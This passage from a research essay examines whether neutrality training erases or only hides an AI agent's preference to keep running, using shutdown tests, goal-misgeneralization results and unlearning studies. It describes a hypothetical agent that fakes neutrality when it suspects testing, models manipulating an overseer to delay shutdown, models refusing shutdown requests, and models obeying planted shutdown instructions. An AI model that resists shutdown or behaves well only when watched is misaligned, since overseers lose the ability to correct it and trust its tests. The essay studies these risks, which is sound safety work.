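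Congdon objects that quasi-desires are too easy to attribute to be informative. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. He adds that a single prompt telling a language model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, and he doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behavior is enough to begin interpreting a model, even if it is inconsistent elsewhere. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether language models have beliefs and desires as an open empirical question. They find that language models' behavior in games suggests the sort of planning that belief and desire require, but they don't think the data are decisive. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think they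 have them, as long as we don't mean anything metaphysically demanding by those terms.

Suppose a language model is neutral under its usual prompt but tries to keep running whenever it plays a character who is afraid of dying. It is unclear what has the preference. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation and its memory, not to the model itself. If preferences belong to these entities, neutrality training changes which entities will arise in future conversations. The earlier entities that wanted to keep running ended with their conversations, so training didn't strictly erase or mask their preference.

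### Belrose and Pope against inner goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend a stronger view. They respond to the argument that training will probably produce AIs that scheme, because so many possible goals would lead an AI to scheme. They think this argument relies on "goal realism", the idea that a goal exists inside an AI prior to its behavior and explains it. They prefer "goal reductionism", on which a trained network has a collection of habits that different situations trigger. On this view, saying that the network has a goal is a way of categorizing some of its behavior, and there is no true goal underlying that behavior.

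Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce a network that stores its goal separately from its machinery for pursuing goals, partly because such a network would be inefficient. It would have to keep a lot of information that was useless for its present goal but might be useful for another, and networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. A commenter replied that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and organisms turned out very modular. That seems a fair reply, so we would have to examine each network to find out whether it stores its goal separately.

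They also argue that we might learn little about what a system does from its inner objective. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for *N* plans for an operation, scores each one with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If *N* is 1, the classifier makes no difference. If *N* is huge, the system finds plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The system doesn't cleverly pursue the goal of avoiding lawsuits in either case, for example by blackmailing the administrators.

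The hospital example gives a good reason not to call every inner score a goal. But a representationalist can agree that this classifier isn't a preference, just as the gated agent's quantity isn't one if it affects nothing. The concealing agent's continuation value is different because the agent plans by working out what would keep it running. Belrose and Pope answer that any inner search uses scores to select among candidates, so a more sophisticated search would have the same problem. It might, but whether a given agent pursues its inner objective coherently is an empirical question about that agent, and the concealing agent is defined as one that does.

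Their most relevant argument, made in a footnote, is that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario, and that a change in goals without such an effect would have no practical consequences. Whether this rules out a hidden preference in the gated agent depends on what counts as a scenario. If only new inputs count, the gated and removed agents behave alike in every scenario, but the difference between them can still matter in practice, because damage or further training could open the gate. If damage and further training also count, the two agents behave differently in some scenarios, so they can have different goals under this argument.

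Even if every difference in goals comes with some difference in behavior, it doesn't follow that goals are patterns of behavior. A commenter pointed out that a reductionist can reduce goals to an internal mechanism instead. Similarly, a reductionist about heat identifies it with the motion of molecules, not with thermometer readings. Belrose and Pope admit that, for this reason, their argument isn't airtight.

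Another reply uses the example of a chess program that we have watched play many games but have never seen promote a pawn to a knight, a move that is rarely a good idea. A list of its past moves gives us no reason to expect that it ever will. But if we think the program is trying to win, we expect it to promote a pawn to a knight when that is the best move. Such predictions can be wrong, as they were for agents that had always found a coin in the same place and learned to go to that place rather than to the coin. But when the predictions are right, describing the program as trying to win is not a matter of choice, because anyone who refuses to do so will predict its moves less well.

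The chess reply refutes the idea that goals are only a convenient way to sort behavior we have already seen. It gives weaker support to goal realism. Dennett could have given the same example, since the short description works however the program chooses its moves.

### Cheese and the objectivity of goals

Rajcic and Søgaard are even more skeptical, concluding that neither behavior nor internal states give an objective measure of goal-directedness. They tried and failed to read goals from networks' weights, and they also criticize a behavioral measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. By that measure, an agent is goal-directed toward something to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is trying to get that thing. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores higher for wanting cheese than one that wanders at random.

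Rajcic and Søgaard then remove the cheese. Every route is now equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders. They conclude that, under the unqualified definition, any agent is goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues have proved the measure is zero in such cases, but answer that zero is then the highest score any behavior could get, so all behaviors are still equally goal-directed toward the cheese.

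The example is a weak objection to the measure, because zero is the right score for every behavior in a maze where no behavior could be evidence of wanting cheese, and adding cheese would fix the problem. It is more useful as a warning about neutrality tests. The concealing agent believes that its trainers will correct any tendency to favor long trajectories, so for that agent the tests are like a maze without cheese, and its random choices in them are not evidence about whether it prefers long trajectories.

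Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there may be no general way to tell which description is right. The same problem arises for a continuation value. An agent that presses the delay button might want more timesteps before its own shutdown, or it might want some copy of it to be running. Neutrality training could remove the first preference without removing the second.

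But we can settle many of these questions by offering the mouse some cream cheese, and those that remain may not matter much. Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, given that the dots it meets are usually flies. One commenter said that if an AI rebuilt the solar system to make more flies that are also black dots, we wouldn't care which it really wanted. A goal can also have a clear general direction even if its exact content is vague. For example, there may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheddar in particular, even though it definitely doesn't want to avoid cheese.

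Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is closer to the concealing agent. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They say that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent, so the example shows only that the measurement is difficult.

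Rajcic and Søgaard also read Dennett as giving up on objective measurement, because several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. That goes further than Dennett did, at least in *Real Patterns*. People may choose different interpretations for different purposes, but they don't choose how well an interpretation predicts. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject objective measures altogether, but they would limit them to suitable settings, and they propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. This is sensible for many purposes, but it won't expose an agent that behaves well because it suspects it is in a simulation.

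### One policy and many preferences

Interpreting an agent's behavior requires an account of what the agent wants and how those wants lead to what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior puts almost no restriction on this combination. They represent an agent's preferences by a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each state. A planner *p* is any procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. The pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

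For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner (a function from reward functions to policies) that maps that reward function to that policy. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't help identify its reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

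We can apply this to an agent that chooses long and short trajectories equally often. Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies but note that their setting also covers pseudo-random ones. So suppose that before each choice the agent makes an internal draw, which comes out "long" half the time and "short" the other half, and always follows the result. It then collects as many coins as it can. We count coins as a share of what is available at the chosen length, so the best run at either length is worth 1. At least four interpretations fit everything this agent does.

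| How the agent decides | What it values |
|---|---|
| Maximizes value and lets the draw break ties | Coins |
| Follows the draw, then collects coins | Coins, and length to any degree, positive or negative |
| Maximizes value | Coins, plus 1 for a long trajectory and 2 for matching the draw |
| Minimizes value | The exact negative of everything in the row above |

The agent in the top row is rational and has no preference about how long it runs. The agent in the row below could badly want to keep running or to stop, but it decides by flipping a coin, so its wishes have no influence.

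The agent in the third row wants to keep running and also wants to appear neutral. When the draw is "long", a long trajectory gives it 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and a short one gives it 1. When the draw is "short", a short trajectory gives it 1 + 2 = 3 and a long one gives it 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore always follows the draw. It would make the same choices if the value it places on a long trajectory were any other number between −2 and 2 instead of 1, so we can't tell from its behavior how much it values running time, or even whether it prefers more or less of it. The last agent pursues the opposite of what it wants, and so it also behaves the same way.

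Choosing the simplest interpretation of an agent's behavior can't distinguish what the agent wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program that produces a pair fitting the agent's policy can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra instructions can turn the policy into an implausible pair, such as a planner that always returns the policy and a reward that is always zero, so some implausible pairs are among the simplest. Reversing the sign of a pair's reward and making its planner minimize that reward also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

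All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since we could rig a language to give any pair a very short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the interpretation we would find reasonable for a human is much more complex than the silly ones. The reasonable interpretation has to specify people's biases exactly. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their Social Security numbers changed what people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

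For the 50/50 chooser, simplicity seems to slightly favor the top row over the third, which has two more values to specify. That result is right for the removed agent but wrong for the concealing agent, whose reasons are more like those in the third row. Always choosing the simpler explanation therefore means missing any agent that has good reasons to look simple.

### No fact, or no behavioral evidence?

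Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behavior alone doesn't settle what an agent prefers. To conclude that there is no fact about what the 50/50 chooser prefers, we also need the premise that only behavior could make a preference real, which the theorem doesn't support. Armstrong and Mindermann don't draw this conclusion. They write of failing to identify the "true decomposition", which assumes that there is one.

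A critic of the paper noted that the same reasoning applies to physics. We explain events by combining laws of nature with initial conditions, and many strange combinations would fit everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that there are no laws of nature. The analogy is imperfect, because one could doubt that people have anything like a reward function in their heads and still be confident that the world has laws. But it shows that having many explanations that fit doesn't prove that none of them is true.

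Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which examining an agent's internal reasoning would help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he will probably beat her. In this hand the two motives have exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same action. If we could see that Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, we would conclude that she wants the money.

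This only works if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. A variable named "probability of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labeled. In a forum exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a rule for getting from brain states to preferences. Contrived rules lead back to Putnam's triviality problem. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that look for beliefs and desires inside language models are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behavior. Chalmers, by contrast, argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that understanding AI systems requires finding their attitudes, such as belief and desire,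 as well as the concepts they represent. These positions are compatible if researchers use behavior in ordinary cases to work out what an inner state represents, and then rely on that state when behavior is uninformative.

Interpretivists reply to the theorem that they never claimed to rely on fit alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people can interpret one another because they share "normative assumptions" about what it is reasonable to want and how rational people are. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, which rules out interpreting an agent as minimizing what it values and counts against saying that an agent strongly wants something when it chooses by flipping a coin.

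It has more trouble choosing between the remaining two interpretations, because an agent that doesn't care about length and an agent that wants to keep running but cares more about appearing neutral are both perfectly rational. Lewis would ask which preferences we should expect in an agent with this history. Training first rewarded staying on and later rewarded neutrality, so the history gives some support to each interpretation. If the two still tie after everything relevant has been considered, Davidson and Dennett would say there is no further fact about which is correct.

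### Interpreting the three agents

The removed agent has no continuation value on any reasonable interpretation.

For an interpretivist like Dennett, the gated agent also has no preference if its gate holds on every input. It then behaves the same as the removed agent, so the best interpretation of one is also the best interpretation of the other. On this view, neutrality training has erased the preference, regardless of what still varies behind the gate.

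Lewis's version has less clear implications for the gated agent. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers but doesn't make him want to be rid of it. He counted this as pain because it is the same state that plays the usual role of pain in other people. Similarly, the quantity in the gated agent is the state that drove its choices before neutrality training. The agent still has a preference for longer trajectories if we compare it with its earlier self, although that preference no longer has any effect. But it may not have one if we compare it with other agents that have been through both stages of training. Lewis thought that several considerations help determine the right comparison and that they can conflict, so the question may not always have an answer.

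The concealing agent has a preference for continuing to run if some evidence would persuade it that it was safe to head for the button. The best overall interpretation has to cover what the agent would do outside the tests too, and the hypothesis that it wants to keep running predicts that behavior much better than the hypothesis that it doesn't care how long it runs. Because training masked the preference, an interpreter who saw only the tests would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent didn't care.

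Interpretivists disagree most about the agent that would never be convinced its trainers were absent, whatever the evidence. If it spends time and effort looking for signs of them, an interpreter can still work out from this behavior what it wants. If it does nothing that an agent whose preference had been removed wouldn't do, Dennett has to treat the two alike and say that it has no hidden preference. Lewis can say that it has one, because the physical facts about the agent include the calculation it uses to decide to look neutral.

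## What neutral test results imply about untested choices

On all four accounts, the concealing agent has a hidden preference if some evidence would convince it that nobody was watching. So two people who disagree about whether a particular agent still has a continuation value may agree on what a preference is. They may disagree only about what the agent would do in a situation nobody has tried, which tests can help settle.

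### What a clean record supports

Suppose testers draw 1,000 situations independently at random, and the agent is neutral in all of them. If its true rate of departure from neutrality in such situations is *r*, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^1000. That probability is 5% when *r* is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, and it is lower when *r* is higher. The 95% upper bound on the departure rate is therefore about 0.3%.

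The upper bound on the agent's rate of departures from neutrality is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower it to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a departure. An agent that made a million choices after its release could depart from neutrality 3,000 times and still have a departure rate of only 0.3%.

A departure from neutrality is also hard to see in a single run, because a neutral agent chooses the long trajectory half the time. Testers would have to put the agent in the same situation repeatedly. They might run it 100 times and count a departure if it chose the long trajectory at least 70 times, which a neutral agent would do in only about one in 25,000 such tests. A thousand tests would take 100,000 runs, and an agent that chose the long trajectory 60% of the time would still pass about 97% of the tests.

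Some departures show up in a single choice. In 1,000 test prompts, the language model that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST never chose any of the three inferior options, such as pressing the button and then taking the smaller coin. The 95% upper bound on how often it would choose one is therefore 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way.

If 5% of the situations an agent meets after release are of a kind the tests never included, the clean record is compatible with an overall departure rate of about 5.3%, because the agent could depart in all of the new situations and in 0.3% of the rest. The concealing agent would depart in exactly the situations that testers find hardest to create. More testing won't always help, because some differences between models are provably undetectable by any feasible behavioral testing.

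### Influencing the overseer

Cullen and colleagues also tried their language models on a new kind of choice. In 100 prompts, the model could influence when a human overseer would shut it down. The prompt they print as an example has these payoffs:

| Option | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 21 coins (probability 0.9) | 46 coins (probability 0.1) | 23.5 |
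| Influence the overseer | 8 coins (probability 0.25) | 30 coins (probability 0.75) | 24.5 |

Influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins by 1, but only because it makes late shutdown more likely. Whether shutdown comes early or late, the model collects fewer coins if it has influenced the overseer. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares 21 + 46 = 67 for leaving the overseer alone with 8 + 30 = 38 for influencing it, and leaves the overseer alone. The prompts are therefore a small test of Neutrality+.

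The default models influenced the overseer in 91% of the prompts and the DReST models in 47%, a difference much too large to be chance. It is somewhat encouraging that DReST training made any difference here, because its training prompts didn't mention overseers or probabilities. But Cullen and colleagues don't report how often the model influenced the overseer before either kind of training. If it did so about half the time, then default training raised the rate and DReST training hardly changed it.

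A rate of 47% is also far from the zero that Neutrality+ requires. The DReST model may have a continuation value and give up coins to make a long run more likely. That value would probably have to come from the model's original training on human writing, because Cullen and colleagues didn't first train this model to value staying on. But an agent that cared only about coins could make the same choice, since influencing the overseer has the higher expected value.

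This suggests a second explanation: neutrality failed to generalize. The model may have learned to be neutral when it picks a length directly but still compare expected coins when it faces a gamble. The wording in the prompt encourages this comparison. Influencing the overseer is said to give "a higher expected value", and the option itself includes the phrase "maximise expected value". The option of leaving the overseer alone has no such recommendation, so some of the models' choices, including the default models' 91%, may be a response to that phrase.

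The model may instead have been picking almost at random. DReST training rewarded it for splitting its choices evenly between two answers, and it may have done the same here. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 47 times or fewer in about 31% of cases, so the result fits this explanation well. But it also fits any true rate from about 37% to 57%.

Near-random picking would be a bad result, even though it would not be evidence of a continuation value. Thornley expects agents that choose randomly between lengths to refuse to pay to change the odds, but in the example this model would give up 13 or 16 coins about half the time. A model this small may just be bad at comparing gambles, so the result would be weak evidence against a prediction about competent agents.

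A follow-up could separate the three explanations by removing the recommendation, shuffling the order of the options and changing the payoffs. In the original prompt, influencing the overseer both delays the expected shutdown and increases the expected number of coins. To separate these two effects, researchers could cut the late payoff for influencing from 30 coins to 20, which lowers the expected value of influencing to 17. They could also swap "early" and "late" throughout the prompt. Influencing the overseer would then make early shutdown more likely but still have the higher expected value, 24.5 against 23.5.

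| Explanation | Influence means later shutdown and fewer expected coins | Influence means earlier shutdown and more expected coins |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation value | Influences more often | Influences less often |
| Neutrality doesn't extend to gambles | Influences less often | Influences more often |
| Near-random picking | Influences about half the time | Influences about half the time |

An agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would decline in both versions. Researchers should also keep a version with the original payoffs and neutral wording, because a model with a continuation value and an interest in expected coins might score near 50% in both of the new versions. In the original version, both tendencies would favor the same choice. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Running the untrained model on the same prompts would provide the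 missing comparison.

A change of this sort has already weakened one report of shutdown resistance. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, some models kept working on math problems after learning that they were about to be shut down. Thorstad says DeepMind researchers told three leading models that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own continued operation should have resisted more, but the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the models had been trying to finish the task, unless they suspected a test.

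If the follow-up revealed a continuation value in the DReST model, the philosophical accounts would largely agree, since the model would be openly giving something up for longer runs. If it revealed none, the result would be harder to interpret. The gated agent would decline to influence the overseer as long as its gate held, and the concealing agent would decline because influencing the overseer would reveal its preference.

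### The coin at the end of the level

In a well-known case, agents seemed to have the right goal until someone changed the test. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

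During training, an agent that wanted the coin would have played the same way as an agent that wanted to go right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and shows that, in general, if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The result doesn't show how likely this is. Ordinary neutrality tests are ambiguous in the same way, because an agent that doesn't care about length would behave the same as one that looks neutral in order to keep running.

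Moving the coin didn't change the agent, since its training was over. So even before the coin moved, it was true that the agent would run past a coin in the middle of the level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, and these agents were much better at pursuing it when it moved. One of them might have played ordinary levels just like the original agent, but it would have been odd to say that the two had the same goal until somebody moved the coin. Behaviorists can accept that the goals already differed, because Thornley's definition of preference covers what an agent would choose.

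It is less clear whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "go right" was the better description. But there may be other levels in which "go right" has no clear meaning, and the agent's training may not have settled what its goal would be there.

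An agent's untested choices also need not be consistent with any goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, then gave them choices between pairs of objects they had not been trained to choose between. For each agent, Brown and Young scored each object using the agent's choices in some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. In this experiment, however, the agents' untested choices were fairly coherent, although the reward had not required them to be.

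A success rate alone can hide a wrong goal. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the ordinary agent was better at surviving and not getting stuck, so it ran into more coins by accident. The DReST model's 47% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

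Modest variety in training can be enough to produce the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Langosco and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to pursue it across the whole level. Variety helped less with a mouse that had learned to go to the top right corner of a maze because the cheese was always there. When the cheese was placed at random within a region around that corner, the mouse kept navigating by location until the region was quite large. A developer therefore can't assume that a little variety in buttons and payoffs will make an agent neutral everywhere.

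### When an agent can recognize a test

The agents in CoinRun weren't hiding anything, so moving the coin once was enough to expose their goal. An agent that knows about testing could behave differently because it is being tested. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 by Needham and colleagues, Williams and colleagues, and Ivanov and Africa as evidence that models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation. This doesn't show that any of these models has a continuation value, but it does mean that the concealing agent's central ability, telling tests from ordinary use, is not purely hypothetical.

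ShutdownMod, which appeared in October 2026, is a method for making shutdown tests more varied and less recognizable. It cuts off a recording of an AI agent at work partway through, inserts a request to shut down and logs what a model does next. The model can check a digital signature to see whether the request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on recordings from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used six kinds of request and ten insertion points for each of 150 tasks or sessions, and collected 63,000 responses.

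Models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but these averages hide a lot of variation. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 0.9% of responses on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In the developers' sessions, its rate rose to 18.2% when the request was simply to stop. Someone who had tested Qwen only on SWE-bench would have badly underestimated how often it failed to comply elsewhere.

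A statistical bound covers little once the situation changes, as the results for Anthropic's Fable 5 illustrate. With the signature check available, its non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 0.0% over 3,000 responses. If the responses had all been independent and compliant, the 95% upper bound would be 0.1%. But they came from only 50 tasks, and 50 independent tests without non-compliance would give a bound of about 6%. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and sent the same requests as plain text, Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time. The model had more reason to doubt those requests, so the higher rate doesn't reveal a hidden wish to keep running.

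Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. But the SWE-chat sessions averaged only 0.43 before the shutdown exchange, so the exchange made them look much more like tests. A tested model might also notice more or less than these judges did.

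Failures to comply also need interpreting. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious (39% of cases), followed by putting the task first (22%). In 18.5% of the cases on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. Compliance can mislead too. When Biyani and colleagues planted unauthorized shutdown requests in files and query results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely refused genuine requests, obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

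The method also misses some of the behavior that matters most for the concealing agent. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They tested whether models resist shutdown to finish an assigned task, but not whether they resist it to pursue goals they acquired in training.

### Using internal structure to predict behavior

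Even someone who cares only about an agent's behavior has a reason to study its internals, because testers can observe only some of its choices, and the way it produces those choices can be evidence about the rest. A developer who found a gate could look for unusual inputs that might get past it. A developer who found that an agent's choices depended on its estimate of the probability of detection would know which belief to change in the next test. Neither developer would have to decide whether the state behind the gate or the estimate was a preference.

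This has worked in simple cases. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees, so a person can read their rules. One agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner of a small grid. Its tree showed that it had learned a route for that particular grid, not how to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the surrounding lava, the agent got stuck, as its rules had suggested it would.

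Language models are much harder to interpret, but researchers have had some success with them too. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. In one task, the model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Earlier research had identified internal states that carry the results of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues copied such a state from a new question into the model while it processed a question it was known to get right. If the answer changed as the comparison required, they predicted that the model would also get the new question right.

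Huang and colleagues compared this causal method with a probe that used the model's activations at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe did better on familiar questions, scoring 0.955 to the causal method's 0.907. After a change as small as a different currency symbol, the probe's score dropped to 0.627, while the causal method scored 0.856. The causal method did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings. A state that the model uses seems to be a better guide to new cases than one that only correlates with correct answers in familiar ones.

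These results concern correct answers, and the method may not predict preferences equally well. It also requires researchers to know how the model normally does the task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where they knew little about how the model worked, Huang and colleagues found no clear advantage over using the model's own confidence. Researchers usually find a mechanism by studying cases in which it is active. But if a hidden continuation value affects choices only when an agent believes it is unobserved, its mechanism might be inactive in every case they study.

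Internal evidence can also lead to a wrong prediction. The agents in CoinRun had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible, which was a good clue that the agent had learned the wrong goal. But the estimates were highest next to the end wall. Anyone who took the critic to represent the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stay there or come back, but it ran through the wall every time. The critic's estimates had helped train the actor but didn't choose its moves.

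An agent's training history can also be used to predict its choices without looking inside it. Brown and Young built a simple model of how training changes the value an agent places on each color and shape, with 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 agents. After fitting it only to agents with one stage of training, they could predict the choices of agents with two stages better than rival models. They also found that values from the first stage tended to persist after the second. This is some reason to suspect that a continuation value could outlast neutrality training. But the second stage did little to discourage the old values, whereas DReST gives less reward to an agent that keeps choosing long trajectories. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, in simple mazes, and trained each agent once.

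Looking inside an agent is therefore most justified when an internal difference might affect a choice that nobody has tested. If the gated agent's gate blocks the quantity behind it on every possible input, knowing that quantity can help predict only what the agent would do after the network itself changed, such as through further training.

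## Whether training removes or suppresses what a network learned

The gated agent is a made-up example, and it would matter much less if training never produced anything like it. Thornley's supporters want agents that, as Thorstad puts it, show no preference for longer trajectories, which is a requirement on the agents' outputs. Several groups have recently tested whether a network that stops producing an output also loses what used to produce it. Most train a network to stop recognizing a feature or stating a fact, which is called "unlearning", and then look for what is left.

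### A feature silenced by its bias

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used networks small enough for them to trace every contribution. Each network is an autoencoder, which is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The input has 16 features, each present one time in ten. An encoder compresses them into four hidden numbers. A decoder uses these to calculate a score for each feature, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative total with zero.

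The network's hidden space has only four dimensions for 16 features, so the features have to share them. In the main experiment, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, so deleting B's direction would delete A's too. Samanta and colleagues instead kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder with a penalty on B's output. That output fell almost to zero, while the network reconstructed A as well as before.

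For example, suppose the score for B is 0.5 on an input that contains B and 0.1 on one that doesn't. If the bias is −0.6, both totals are negative, so the output is 0 for both inputs even though their scores still differ. If the bias rises to −0.2, the outputs become 0.3 and 0.

Restoring only B's old bias had roughly this effect. Samanta and colleagues measured how often the network ranked an input with B above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 100 networks, the average rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was partial. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

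A larger output doesn't by itself show that a network kept what it learned. When Samanta and colleagues replaced B's negative totals with their absolute values, the output rose, but the ranking score was 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the networks now responded more to A than to B. Restoring a bias is better evidence because it shifts every total by the same amount and can't change the order of the scores. The scores must therefore have distinguished B from A while the output was silent.

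Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed encoder guaranteed the hidden numbers would still carry B. Training could have ruined the decoder's score for B, but in all 100 networks B still raised its own score. The penalty didn't require training to remove this effect entirely, because with the encoder fixed, one of the best possible responses to the penalty is to shrink B's output to a seventeenth of its size, which leaves the network's ability to detect B intact.

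### When the representation weakens

The result changed when Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder too. This table gives averages for 30 networks of each kind. The probe scores measure how well B can be detected from the hidden numbers, and guessing again scores 0.5.

| Test for B after suppression | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output with the old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
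| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| More flexible, tree-based probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Tree-based probe with noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

With a trained encoder, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank to about a hundredth of its original size. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe found almost nothing. The more flexible probe could still detect B, but a little noise hid that trace too. "Suppressed but intact" therefore describes the first column well, while the second is closer to removal, though not complete removal.

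This weakening happens even without the penalty on B. Samanta and colleagues started from networks that had already suppressed B and trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's contribution still shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they also kept B out of the inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2, so the shrinkage came from B interfering with the other features.

They prove a simplified version of this. If B varies independently of the features the network still has to reconstruct, the average error on those features is

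L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) × vᵀHv

Here *v* is B's contribution to the hidden numbers, σ² is B's variance, *n* is the number of features, and *H* measures how strongly each direction in the hidden space disturbs the other outputs. Training reduces the parts of *v* that disturb those outputs, but this pressure doesn't affect the remaining parts. The proof holds the rest of the network fixed, which real training doesn't.

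Other small design changes also affected the results. In networks with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the ranking score only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In networks with a smooth output function that doesn't cut off at zero, the typical output fell from 0.136 to 0.007 but still ranked inputs almost as well as before. The feature was only weakened in those networks, and anyone who compared the tiny outputs could have found it. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way.

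### Neurons that learn to suppress

The best evidence of suppression in language models comes from *Erase or Hide?*, by Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025). They used six existing methods to make two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, unlearn facts about celebrities. They then examined which neurons had changed their influence on the correct answers.

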